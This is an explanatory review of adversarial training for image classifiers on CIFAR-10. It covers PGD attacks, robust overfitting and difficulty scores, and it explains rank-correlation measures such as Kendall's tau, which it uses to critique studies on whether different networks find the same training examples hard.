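# Do different neural networks find the same training examples hard under adversarial training?

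## What makes a training example hard under adversarial training?

Adversarial training trains neural networks, most often image classifiers, to give the right answer even when someone has altered the input to mislead them. During training, the network sees altered images in place of the originals and learns to label them correctly. A network may label an attacked photograph of a ship correctly after a few epochs (passes through the training set) but still get an attacked photograph of a cat wrong a hundred epochs later, which makes the cat a hard example. Dong, Xu and colleagues found in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) that networks of different designs tend to agree on which images are hard. It is less clear whether they agree because of the images themselves or because of tendencies the networks share.

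### Attacks and adversarial training

An image classifier is a function that takes in pixel values and returns a probability for each class. Its output also depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The cross-entropy loss on one image is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. The loss is 0.11 when p is 0.9, 0.69 when p is 0.5, and 4.61 when p is 0.01. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower the total loss over the training set.

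*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) reported that a hardly perceptible change to an image, chosen to maximise a network's error, could make the network misclassify it. An image changed in this way is called an adversarial example. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow et al., 2014) gave a quick way to make them, the fast gradient sign method. It computes how a small increase in each pixel value would affect the loss, then shifts every value by the same small amount in the direction that raises the loss.

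An attacker with no limits could replace the whole picture, so researchers set a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon). It usually caps how much each pixel value can change. On a scale from 0 to 255, a budget of 8/255 lets each value change by at most 8.

One large step is a crude way to use that budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps, the standard attack. One update reads:

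x′ ← Π( x′ + α · sign(∇L(f(x′), y)) )

Here x′ is the current altered image, y is its correct label, α is the step size and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The projection Π moves any pixel value outside the budget back to the nearest allowed value. Suppose a pixel's original value is 120, the budget is 8 levels, the step is 2, and a random start has put the pixel at 127. If the gradient is positive, the step takes the pixel to 129, one level over the budget, and the projection returns it to 128. If the gradient is negative, the pixel goes to 125. The attack updates all pixels at once and repeats this, often ten times.

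Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over δ within ε of L(fθ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ) ]

In the inner maximisation, with the weights θ held fixed, the attacker searches for the perturbation δ that most increases the loss on image i. The outer minimisation searches for weights that keep these worst-case losses low. In practice, for each batch of images, the program runs PGD against the current weights and then makes one ordinary weight update on the altered images. This version is called PGD-AT.

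Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced TRADES, the best-known method related to PGD-AT, in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). PGD-AT minimises the loss on the attacked image alone, whereas TRADES minimises the loss on the clean image plus a weighted penalty for how far an attack can move the network's predicted probabilities from those for the clean image.

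Most of the evidence on hard examples comes from one dataset, CIFAR-10, and two families of network, ResNet and Wide ResNet (WRN). CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, such as planes, cats and ships, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. ResNet-18 has 18 layers and uses shortcut connections that add a block's input to its output, which makes deep networks easier to train. A WRN has the same shortcuts but many more channels in each layer. Its name gives its depth and width, so WRN-28-10 has 28 layers and ten times the basic width.

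### From losses to a ranking

For fixed weights, the inner maximisation gives each training image an adversarial loss, which is the network's loss on the worst perturbed version of the image that the attack finds.

An attack raises the loss more on hard images than on easy ones. In a simple classifier with two classes and a straight decision boundary, the loss can be written as log(1 + e^−m), where m is an image's distance from the boundary, positive on the correct side. An attack of size 2 cuts an easy image's distance from 6 to 4, which raises its loss from 0.002 to 0.018. The same attack moves a hard image from distance 1 to −1, on the wrong side, and raises its loss from 0.31 to 1.31. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proved a similar result for the gradients of the loss in such a classifier, provided the attack is not too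 large. They also trained networks on CIFAR-10 with attack budgets from 0 to 8/255. As the budget grew, the average error rose markedly on the 10,000 hardest images but hardly changed on the 10,000 easiest.

To compare two networks, one could set their losses side by side. Here are invented numbers for three images:

| Image | Loss in network A | Rank in A | Loss in network B | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
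| Ship | 0.20 | 1 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Frog | 1.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 2 |
| Cat | 2.60 | 3 | 0.90 | 3 |

Network B has fitted all three images more closely. A rule that called every loss above 1.0 hard would pick out two images in A and none in B, although both networks put the ship first and the cat last. Such differences of scale are common, because a larger network or a longer run drives training losses down. Multiplying all of a network's logits (the raw class scores from which it computes probabilities) by the same positive number also changes its cross-entropy losses, but none of its decisions. Croce and Hein (2020) discussed this weakness of the loss in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Researchers therefore often compare ranks instead of losses. However, a ranking discards the size of the gaps, so two images with losses of 0.0010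 and 0.0011 occupy different ranks, just as the frog and the cat do.

### The difficulty scores in use

The most direct score is the adversarial loss at a single checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), and Dong, Xu and colleagues used the losses of trained networks in this way. The score describes only one network and depends on when the checkpoint is saved. After enough epochs of PGD-AT, the network fits almost the whole training set, including the attacked images, so an image that it got wrong for 150 epochs and fitted in the last 50 may look easy.

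Averaging an image's loss over the whole training run takes its history into account. In *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) attacked each image afresh at every epoch, averaged its losses, and converted the average into a percentile. The percentile is the share of images in the dataset with a lower average loss, plus half the share of ties, so an image with a value of 0.9 is harder than about nine tenths of the set. The paper's sample pictures are labelled in the opposite direction, with 0.9994 for an easy plane and 0.0004 for a hard one, so anyone who reuses the score should check its direction. The easy planes in these pictures look much alike, while the hard ones are varied and atypical.

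A simpler measure is how often the network succeeds, regardless of the size of the loss. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, defined the learning stability of an example as the share of epochs in which the network classifies its attacked version correctly. An image whose attacked version the network classifies correctly only in the last 50 of 200 epochs would score 0.25. Lee and colleagues instead add up errors over the run. If these are errors on attacked images, their total ranks the examples in the reverse order.

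Counting is coarse, however. A run of 160 epochs allows only 161 possible values for 50,000 images, and Dong, Liu and Shang had only about 1,600 distinct values even after averaging ranks over ten runs. That was enough to divide the dataset into ten bands, but it leaves many ties in a full ranking. Otherwise, the choice between losses and counts seems to matter little. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.95 between difficulty measured by average loss and by average error, for both ResNet-18 and a Wide ResNet. They preferred the loss because it is finer-grained.

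Another test of hardness is whether an image survives a strong attack. The usual choice is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein built from four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that shrink the step size when progress stalls, one with cross-entropy and one with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits. The third, FAB, looks for a small change that crosses the decision boundary, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search without gradients. An image survives only if all four fail. AutoAttack is also still the standard test for whole networks. *Auto-ART* (2026) takes its comparison models from the March 2026 standings of RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores CIFAR-10 entries with AutoAttack at 8/255.

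Testing whether images survive an attack at one checkpoint divides them into two groups but doesn't rank the images within each group. Timing can rank them. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, followed 1,000 validation images through a collapse in robustness and recorded when each became vulnerable to a ten-step PGD attack and stayed vulnerable for three consecutive checkpoints. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, measured timing within a single attack by recording the PGD step at which the network first misclassified the image. In small networks trained on images of clothing, these step counts separated stronger networks from weaker ones more clearly than the loss curves did.

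The last score is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer, with no fixed budget. This is effectively the image's distance from the decision boundary, so here a small value means a hard example. Dong, Liu and Shang estimated it with an iterative attack in steps of 1/255 and found that images with low learning stability tend to lie close to the boundary. Researchers are still developing attacks that search for this smallest perturbation, and *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) combines several of them into ensembles.

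### What a weak attack misses

All of these scores depend on an attack, which may miss the worst case. PGD searches only within the perturbation budget, so the loss it finds is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. For the smallest successful perturbation, an attack gives an upper bound, because it can show that a change of 5/255 suffices but not that 4/255 would fail. If the attack fell short by the same amount on every image, the ranking would stay the same. Uneven shortfalls can change it, for example by making an image with a true worst-case loss of 2.0 look easy because the attack reached only 0.4.

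Mądry and colleagues had evidence that such cases are rare. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist that gradient methods would rarely find. Croce and Hein later attributed some of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and others to the cross-entropy loss. When the logits are very large, the probability of the correct class rounds to 1 and the gradient rounds to zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. They tested more than 50 published defences with AutoAttack, and for 13 models the robust accuracy (the share of attacked test images that the network still classifies correctly) was more than ten percentage points lower than reported.

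The gap between accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack is smaller with ordinary adversarial training, but it remains. The best ResNet-18 that Dong, Xu and colleagues trained with PGD-AT on CIFAR-10 classified 52.6% of test images correctly under ten-step PGD and 47.7% under AutoAttack, a stronger attack. The model therefore classified about one image in twenty correctly under PGD but not under AutoAttack, and a ranking based on PGD may underestimate how hard these images are.

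Very short attacks are much worse. Pan studied catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse that occurs in training against one-step attacks, and found that robust accuracy measured with a three-step PGD attack rose to 86% while the ten-step version was breaking the network. Three steps of 2/255 can change a pixel value by at most 6/255, so the short attack could not even reach the edge of the budget from the original image, and difficulty scores based on it would be close to worthless.

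### Robust overfitting

Much of the interest in hard examples comes from a slower failure called robust overfitting, which also occurs under strong multi-step attacks. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named it in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, which showed that after a certain point in adversarial training, accuracy on attacked test images falls while accuracy on attacked training images is still rising. In ordinary training, continuing until the network fits the training set perfectly usually does no harm, and test accuracy often keeps improving.

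On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, their network reached its lowest error on attacked test images, 43.2%, shortly after the training schedule first cut the learning rate (the size of the weight updates) at epoch 100. By the end of training, the error had risen to 51.4%. It also rose on other datasets, most severely on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, where it went from 62.7% to 85.5% at a budget of 4/255. With TRADES, the error on CIFAR-10 rose from 44.1% to 50.6%. The simplest remedy was to stop early and keep the best checkpoint, which let plain PGD-AT match the published result for TRADES.

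The fall also appears under AutoAttack, so it is not an artefact of testing with PGD. In the ResNet-18 run of Dong, Xu and colleagues, accuracy under AutoAttack dropped from 47.7% at the best checkpoint to 41.8% at the last, while accuracy on clean test images rose by about a point. Lee and colleagues found that when the learning rate dropped, accuracy on the easiest attacked training images stayed the same, but the network began to fit the hardest ones, just as its accuracy on attacked test images started to fall.

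## How does Kendall's tau measure agreement between two rankings?

The hardest images for one network are of wider interest only if they are also hard for other networks. To check this, researchers rank the images by difficulty for each of two networks and measure how well the rankings match. Dong and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which was 0.78 for two architectures and 0.85 for two runs of the same architecture. Kendall proposed tau in *A new measure of rank correlation* (1938) as a coefficient that was easy to calculate and had a natural interpretation. It is calculated by counting pairs of images.

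### Counting pairs

Pick any two images and note which of them each network finds harder. If both networks pick the same image, the pair is concordant, and if they pick different ones, it is discordant. A set of n images contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If C pairs are concordant, K are discordant and no images tie, then:

τ = (C − K) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Tau is 1 when the rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For unrelated rankings it is 0 on average.

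Suppose network A ranks six images, from hardest to easiest, as 1 2 3 4 5 6, and network B ranks them as 2 1 3 4 6 5. The networks disagree about the order of images 1 and 2 and the order of images 5 and 6, so 2 of the 15 pairs are discordant and 13 are concordant. Tau is (13 − 2)/15, or 0.73.

If network B's ranking instead swaps A's first and last images, giving 6 2 3 4 5 1, nine pairs are discordant, because image 6 has moved ahead of all five others and image 1 has also dropped behind images 2, 3, 4 and 5. Tau falls to (6 − 9)/15, or −0.2, although four of the six images have not moved. In the ranking 2 1 3 4 6 5, four images moved and tau stayed high, because each moved only one place. The number of discordant pairs equals the number of swaps between neighbours needed to turn one ranking into the other, so one long move can lower tau as much as many short ones.

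Without ties, every pair is either concordant or discordant. If p is the concordant share, then τ = p − (1 − p), so p = (1 + τ)/2. A tau of 0.78 means that the two networks order 89% of pairs alike, and a tau of 0.85 means 92.5%. These percentages are higher than the coefficients because two unrelated rankings would order about half the pairs alike.

The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 form about 1.25 billion pairs. At a tau of 0.78, two networks put about 137 million of those pairs, or 11%, in opposite orders. On average, each image is out of order with about 5,500 others. A program can count the pairs in opposite orders without checking every pair. It sorts the images by one network's losses, then counts the exchanges of adjacent images needed to sort them by the other's. For n images, this takes time roughly proportional to n log n.

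### Ties and yes/no scores

Ties are rare when the score is a loss, but common when it is a count of epochs. A tied pair is neither concordant nor discordant, so it adds nothing to the numerator of tau while still counting in the denominator. As a result, even two identical sets of scores would get a tau below 1. Kendall published a correction in 1945, now known as tau-b:

τ_b = (C − K) / √(P_A × P_B)

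Here P_A is the number of pairs in which network A gives the two examples different scores, and P_B is the same for network B. With no ties, both equal n(n − 1)/2 and the formula reduces to the original one. Two identical sets of scores again get a value of 1, even when they contain ties.

Tau-b becomes harder to interpret when the score has only two values, such as whether an image survives AutoAttack. Here are invented results for 200 images:

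| | Survives in network B | Fails in network B |
|---|---|---|
| Survives in network A | 91 | 9 |
| Fails in network A | 9 | 91 |

A pair is concordant if one image survives in both networks and the other fails in both, which gives 91 × 91 = 8,281 pairs. It is discordant if one image survives only in A and the other only in B, which gives 9 × 9 = 81 pairs. In each network, 100 images survive and 100 fail, so P_A and P_B are both 100 × 100 = 10,000, and tau-b is (8,281 − 81)/10,000 = 0.82.

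The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between two yes/no variables, called the phi coefficient, gives the same number. If a and d are the cells of the table where the networks agree, and b and c are the cells where they disagree, Weisstein, in *Phi Coefficient*, gives the formula as:

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

In a two-by-two table, ad is the number of concordant pairs and bc is the number of discordant pairs. P_A is the product of the two row totals, and P_B is the product of the two column totals. Tau-b and phi are therefore equal for any such table.

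With continuous losses, a tau of 0.82 would mean that the two networks put 91% of image pairs in the same order. In the invented table, they put only 42% of the 19,900 pairs in the same order, and most of the rest are tied. The share of images with the same outcome in both networks is also 91% (182 of 200), but the two percentages match only because exactly half the images survive in each network.

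Pan reported a mean Kendall's tau of 0.82 between healthy models, based on which images each model solves under AutoAttack. This value must include a correction for ties, since the uncorrected tau of two yes/no scores can hardly exceed 0.5. It is not comparable with Dong and colleagues' 0.78 and 0.85, because it does not reflect the order among solved images or among unsolved ones, and it depends on how many images are solved.

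### Spearman's rho and the footrule

Spearman's rho is the Pearson correlation computed on ranks. If d is the difference between an image's two ranks, and there are no ties, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Another measure, Spearman's footrule, adds up the differences without squaring them. For the six images, with network A's order fixed at 1 2 3 4 5 6, the measures come out as follows:

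| Network B's order | Discordant pairs | Kendall's tau | Spearman's rho | Footrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 1 3 4 6 5 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 4 |
| 6 2 3 4 5 1 | 9 | −0.20 | −0.43 | 10 |

Durbin and Stuart (1951), in *Inversions and Rank Correlation Coefficients*, showed that rho also depends on the discordant pairs, but weights each one by the distance between the two images in one of the rankings. For example, when network B exchanges images 1 and 6, the nine discordant pairs are between one and five places apart in network A's ranking. Their distances add up to 25, which is half the sum of the squared rank differences. When two networks broadly agree, most of the discordant pairs are images ranked close together, and these pairs lower rho only slightly. Rho is therefore usually higher than tau for the same two rankings.

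Tau and rho can also be written as averages over random draws, as in *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations* (2025). Tau is the average score over random pairs of images, where a pair scores +1 if the two networks order it the same way and −1 if they do not. Rho uses random triples. The first image is compared with the second in network A and with the third in network B, and the triple scores +1 if the first image is harder in both comparisons or easier in both, and −1 otherwise. Rho is three times the average score. Tau therefore depends on how both networks order the same two images, while rho depends on whether an image has a similar overall position in both rankings.

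The footrule matters here because Liu and colleagues did not report tau. They reported the D-distance, the mean absolute difference between an image's percentile ranks in two difficulty rankings. This is the footrule, F, divided by n². Diaconis and Graham (1977), in *Spearman's Footrule as a Measure of Disarray*, proved that F can be neither smaller than the number of discordant pairs nor more than twice as large:

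K ≤ F ≤ 2K

It follows that K lies between F/2 and F. Without ties, the formula for tau can be written as 1 − 4K/(n(n − 1)). For a large dataset n(n − 1) is almost the same as n², so putting F in place of K gives the lowest possible tau, and F/2 gives the highest:

1 − 4D ≤ τ ≤ 1 − 2D (approximately)

For example, Liu and colleagues reported a D-distance of 0.0299 between a ResNet-18 and a 34-layer Wide ResNet, each trained for 200 epochs, so tau was between about 0.88 and 0.94. The reported distance is an average over four runs, but the bounds also apply to averages because they are linear in D. This range is not directly comparable with Dong and colleagues' 0.78 because Liu and colleagues ranked images by their average loss over all of training.

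The conversion is precise only when the rankings are close. Two random rankings have an expected D-distance of about 1/3, the average distance between two points placed at random on a line of length 1. At that distance, the bounds allow any tau from −0.33 to 0.33. Liu and colleagues gave the expected distance as 0.375, which is too high.

### Agreement about the hardest images

Tau gives every pair of images the same weight, whether both are very easy or both are very hard. Claims about hard examples concern only the top of the ranking, and tau can be a poor measure of agreement there.

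Suppose two networks rank the 50,000 images identically, except that the hardest 5,000 and the next hardest 5,000 swap places. This swap makes 25 million pairs discordant, which is only 2% of the total. Tau is therefore 0.96, even though the two lists of the hardest 5,000 images share no images. If the networks instead agree exactly on the hardest 5,000 and their order, but rank the other 45,000 independently, tau is only about 0.19. By mixing arrangements like these, one could build rankings with a tau of 0.78 and any overlap among the hardest 5,000, from none to complete.

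Top-k overlap directly measures agreement at the top of the rankings. It is the share of one network's k hardest images that are also among the other's k hardest. For unrelated rankings of n images, it averages k/n, so the expected overlap for the hardest tenth is 10%. It ignores the order of images within the two lists and can change considerably with k.

When a paper reports only tau, estimating the overlap requires an assumption about how the two sets of losses are related. The usual one is a bivariate normal model, in which each set follows a bell curve and the two have a Pearson correlation r. The losses themselves need not follow a bell curve, as long as some rescaling that keeps their order would make the model fit. *Bayesian Estimation of Kendall's tau Using a Latent Normal Approach* (2017) states the link between tau and r, known as Greiner's relation:

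τ = (2/π) arcsin(r)

Solving for r gives r = sin(πτ/2), so a tau of 0.78 corresponds to an r of 0.94. The same model gives Spearman's rho, as (6/π) arcsin(r/2) for a large sample, and the expected overlap:

| Kendall's tau | Pearson's r | Spearman's rho | Overlap in hardest 10% | Overlap in hardest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 76% | 64% |
| 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 84% | 75% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10% | 1% |

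At a tau of 0.78, the two networks would share about 3,800 of their hardest 5,000 images, but only about 320 of their hardest 500. A paper that reported a Spearman's rho of 0.94 for the same two networks would seem to have found much closer agreement, so it is important to check which coefficient a paper uses.

Yes/no scores also need care because, under this model, phi depends on where the cutoff between hard and easy falls. If tau on the losses is 0.78 and each network's images are split at the median, phi is also 0.78. If the same losses are used to separate the hardest tenth from the rest, phi falls to 0.73.

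Real rankings may not fit the normal model. Late in adversarial training, for example, a network may have fitted thousands of easy images so closely that their order is mostly noise. This would lower tau without affecting agreement about hard images, so the overlap would be higher than the normal model predicts.

Vigna (2014), in *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*, compared rankings of about four million pages of English Wikipedia. One ranking counted the links to each page, and another used PageRank, which also accounts for how important the linking pages are. These two shared 18 of their top 20 pages, yet tau was only 0.75. Much of the disagreement was among obscure pages, and tau was 0.31 for those with only one or two incoming links. Tau could also be too high. It was 0.92 between two measures of how near a page is to the rest of the encyclopedia, although one of them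 put almost isolated pages at the top.

Vigna's remedy was a weighted tau. The top item has a weight of 1, the next 1/2, the next 1/3 and so on, and each pair counts in proportion to the sum of its two items' weights. Weighting raised the 0.75 to 0.95 and lowered the 0.92 to 0.28. For the six images, ordinary tau is 0.87 whether the networks disagree only about the order of the hardest two or only about the order of the easiest two. Weighted tau is 0.76 in the first case and 0.94 in the second.

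However, the result depends on the choice of weights. When Vigna used logarithmic weights, which fall more slowly, the results were almost the same as for ordinary tau. Weights that fall with the square of the rank gave a correlation of 1.00 between the link count and PageRank, which hid all their differences. Even the weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on are steep for a dataset as large as CIFAR-10, where the hardest image would supply about 9% of the total weight and the hardest 500 about 60%. For a claim about the hardest tenth of the images, top-k overlap at a few values of k is easier to interpret.

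*Weighting by Tying* (2023) lists several other weighted measures that favour the top ranks, including versions of Spearman's rho. *Generalized Distances between Rankings* (Kumar and Vassilvitskii, 2010) also lets the penalty for a discordant pair depend on how different its two items are, so swapping near-duplicates adds little to the distance. If the difference were measured in loss, swapping two images with nearly equal losses would barely change the distance.

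### Why a p-value adds little

Software that computes tau usually also gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if the two rankings were unrelated. Kendall's 1938 paper already gave the distribution of tau over all possible rankings, which quickly approaches a bell curve as the number of items grows. Its standard deviation is:

√( 2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1)) )

If two rankings are unrelated, tau has a standard deviation of about 0.03 for 500 independent examples, so a tau of 0.78 is 26 standard deviations from zero. For 50,000 examples the standard deviation is 0.003, and even a tau of 0.01 would be statistically significant, although the networks would order only 50.5% of pairs the same way. Two networks trained on the same images and labels are very unlikely to produce unrelated rankings, so ruling that out shows almost nothing about how closely they agree.

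The uncertainty of the measured tau is a more useful figure. *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (2010) gives the variance of tau under the bivariate normal model. For a tau of 0.78, the formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.011 with 500 images and 0.001 with 50,000. Dong and colleagues plotted only 500 images but calculated their tau of 0.85 from the losses of all the training samples, so the choice of images adds very little uncertainty to it. However, the formula treats the two trained networks as fixed. Retraining either one with a new random seed would change its losses and therefore tau, and the size of that change cannot be estimated by adding more images.

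## How closely do architectures agree?

Different architectures adversarially trained on the same images produce similar difficulty rankings. Dong, Xu and colleagues found a Kendall's tau of 0.78 between two architectures, compared with 0.85 between two runs of one architecture. Two other studies, one by Dong, Liu and Shang and one by Liu and colleagues, also reported close agreement, using scores taken over a whole training run. All three studies leave gaps in the evidence, and one of Liu and colleagues' tables is inconsistent about how much two runs of the same setting differ.

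### Losses of trained networks

Dong, Xu and colleagues compared networks to support their explanation of robust overfitting. Training normally uses one-hot labels, which set the target probability at 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. They argued that this target is too confident for images near the decision boundary, and that robustness falls once a network memorises such labels. This explanation requires the same images to be hard in every run, because the labels would be an unlikely cause if the hard images varied between runs.

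They therefore trained two networks with PGD-AT, using the same architecture but different random seeds. A seed usually determines the initial weights, the order of the training images and the random starting points of the attack. They calculated the adversarial loss of every training image in both networks, which gave the tau of 0.85. They also plotted the losses of 500 images, sorted by loss in the first network. Images with higher losses in the first network tended to have higher losses in the second.

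The comparison between architectures used one WRN-28-10 and one ResNet-18, again trained with PGD-AT, and gave a tau of 0.78. The WRN is deeper and much wider but has the same basic design, so this mainly tests the effect of size.

Dong, Xu and colleagues do not state which checkpoint they used for either value, which could matter. Their ResNet-18 classified 52.6% of test images correctly under ten-step PGD at its best checkpoint and 44.9% at its last. Between the two checkpoints, the network fits many of the hard training images, so by the end the ranking depends more on small differences between low losses. One of their TRADES runs, which used common safeguards against overfitting, ended with the network classifying 97.3% of attacked training images correctly. A large network also tends to fit its training set sooner than a small one, so a WRN-28-10 and a ResNet-18 saved at the same epoch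 may be at different stages of fitting the hard images.

They also did not say which images the 0.78 covers. They calculated the losses of all the training images for both architectures but plotted only 500. If the coefficient comes from those 500 and they were chosen at random, the sampling error would be about 0.011, and the value for the full training set would almost certainly lie between 0.75 and 0.81, still below 0.85.

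A more serious weakness is that each value comes from a single pair of networks and has no error bar, so these results don't show how much tau would change with new seeds. The group did train ResNet-18 three times to measure its accuracy, which was 52.62% at the best checkpoint under ten-step PGD, with a standard deviation of 0.10 points. Those three networks make three pairs, so they could also have provided a range for seed agreement. The stable accuracy doesn't show that the seeds agree, because two networks can each classify 52.6% of the images correctly but succeed on different images.

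The description of the 0.85 agreement between seeds also omits the architecture. It was most likely ResNet-18, which the group used in most of its experiments on robust overfitting, and the dataset was most likely CIFAR-10. If so, the study has no such figure for WRN-28-10, a larger network that might be more or less consistent from run to run.

### Scores taken over a whole run

The choice of checkpoint matters less when the score covers all of training. Dong, Liu and Shang ranked images by learning stability, the share of epochs in which the network correctly classifies the attacked version of an image. They compared rankings across different seeds, numbers of epochs, training methods and architectures.

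They compared a ResNet-18, a WRN-16-10 and a VGG-19. VGG-19 is an older 19-layer design without shortcut connections, so it differs from a ResNet-18 in structure as well as size. Including it makes the comparison broader than one between two residual networks.

The training methods were PGD-AT, TRADES and MART. MART resembles TRADES, but it multiplies each image's penalty by one minus the probability the network gives the correct class on the clean image. The penalty is multiplied by 0.1 for an image with a probability of 0.9 and by 0.7 for one with a probability of 0.3. MART therefore puts more weight on images the network finds hard, so one might expect it to change how the images rank by difficulty.

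For each comparison, Dong, Liu and Shang plotted the two sets of ranks against each other and printed Spearman's rho on the plot. They described the ranking as consistent across all these changes and concluded that learning stability can reflect an example's intrinsic hardness relative to others. Their coefficients aren't directly comparable with a tau of 0.78, because rho is usually higher than tau for the same two rankings.

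The architectures agree only on how images rank by learning stability. An image's score varies a great deal with the length of training, because a network eventually fits almost every training image. If a network learns an image at epoch 100 and classifies it correctly from then on, the image scores 0.375 in a run of 160 epochs and 0.5 in a run of 200.

The comparison with WRN-16-10 may also involve a change of training schedule. In their standard settings, Dong, Liu and Shang trained Wide ResNets for 120 epochs and first cut the learning rate at epoch 100, but trained the other architectures for 160 epochs and first cut it at epoch 80. Networks fit many of their hardest images only after the first cut, and the time after it is half of the run for a ResNet-18 but only a sixth for a Wide ResNet. If the comparison used these settings, close agreement would be more impressive, but any disagreement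 could come from the schedule instead of the architecture.

They tested three other scores in the same way:

- the probability of the correct class on the clean image, at the most robust checkpoint
- the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer, at the same checkpoint
- the first epoch in which the network classifies the attacked image correctly

These measures were also consistent across seeds, methods and architectures, but less so than learning stability. This is probably because each depends on a single moment in training. If a network classifies an image correctly by luck in epoch 5 and then gets it wrong until epoch 90, the image's first successful epoch is 5 instead of 90, but its learning stability changes by only 1/160.

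Dong, Xu and colleagues used losses from trained networks, so their 0.78 and 0.85 may be lower than a score covering the whole run would give. But Dong, Liu and Shang preferred learning stability because it was the most consistent of the four scores, so a difficulty score chosen for some other reason would probably agree less well across architectures.

### Average changes in rank

Liu and colleagues ranked images by average loss over the whole training run and compared the rankings by D-distance, the mean absolute difference between an image's percentiles in two rankings. For example, an image at 0.90 in one ranking and 0.93 in the other has a difference of 0.03. Multiplying D by 50,000, the number of images in the CIFAR-10 training set, gives the average number of places an image moves.

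They trained a ResNet-18 for either 100 or 200 epochs and a WRN-34-10 for 200. They report using PGD with a budget of 8/255 throughout. Two runs of the same setting were 0.0159 to 0.0189 apart, which means the average image moved about 800 to 950 places. The two lengths of ResNet-18 training were 0.0232 apart. The WRN was 0.0299 from the ResNet-18 trained for 200 epochs and 0.0355, or about 1,800 places per image on average, from the one trained for 100.

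A distance of 0.0355 puts tau between 0.86 and 0.93, slightly below the range of 0.88 to 0.94 for 0.0299. A single estimate requires a model of the scores. In the bivariate normal model, both D and 1 − τ shrink in proportion to √(1 − r) as the Pearson correlation r approaches 1, and their ratio gives:

τ ≈ 1 − 2√2 · D

By this conversion, a D-distance of 0.0355 corresponds to a tau of about 0.90, and 0.0299 to about 0.92. A tau of 0.78 corresponds to a D-distance of about 0.078, or 3,900 places, and a tau of 0.85 to about 0.053, or 2,650 places. The rankings of Liu and colleagues therefore agree with each other much more closely than those of Dong, Xu and colleagues, both between architectures and between seeds.

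Averaging over epochs could explain the difference. In a simple model, each loss is a stable part plus random noise. To raise seed agreement from a tau of 0.85 to the 0.95 implied by a distance of 0.0189, averaging would have to cut the noise variance to about an eighth, which would take eight independent checkpoints. Successive epochs are not independent, but 100 of them could plausibly contain as much information as eight independent checkpoints.

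Liu and colleagues concluded that architecture and training duration have little influence on difficulty. They averaged each distance over four runs and called the variances negligible because all were below 0.012. But a variance of 0.012 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.11, three times the largest distance between architectures. If they meant a standard deviation of 0.012, it would still be about as large as the difference between the distance separating two WRN runs (0.0178) and the distance from a WRN to a ResNet-18 (0.0299). The true spread may be far smaller, but the published limit doesn't show that. Liu and colleagues also don't explain how they paired the four runs.

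### A contradiction in the distances

Alongside the distances between architectures, Liu and colleagues report distances between ResNet-18 models trained on clean images, on images attacked with the one-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM), or on images attacked with PGD. Two runs on the same kind of images were 0.0189 apart for clean images, 0.0843 for FGSM and 0.0857 for PGD. Runs on different kinds were 0.0607 apart for clean and FGSM, 0.1677 for FGSM and PGD, and 0.1713 for clean and PGD.

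The two halves are inconsistent. The left half, which supposedly describes PGD training, gives a distance of 0.0189 between two ResNet-18 runs of 100 epochs. The right half gives 0.0189 for two clean runs and 0.0857 for PGD, which is more than four times as large. A different training length cannot explain the discrepancy, because the left half gives 0.0159 for runs of 200 epochs. The exact match to four decimal places is also unlikely to be a coincidence.

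The simplest explanation for the match is that Liu and colleagues filled the left half with results from clean training. If so, two PGD runs really are 0.0857 apart, which implies a tau between 0.66 and 0.83, or about 0.76 in the normal model.

That value is surprisingly low. Dong, Xu and colleagues found a tau of 0.85 between seeds from the losses of trained networks, and an average over the whole run should be less noisy than a loss at one checkpoint. But in the model of a stable part plus noise, a tau of 0.76 would require almost three times as much noise as a tau of 0.85. This suggests the 0.0857 is too large, and the left half could be correct as described. The comparison is not decisive, because the two studies may have used different checkpoints or training details.

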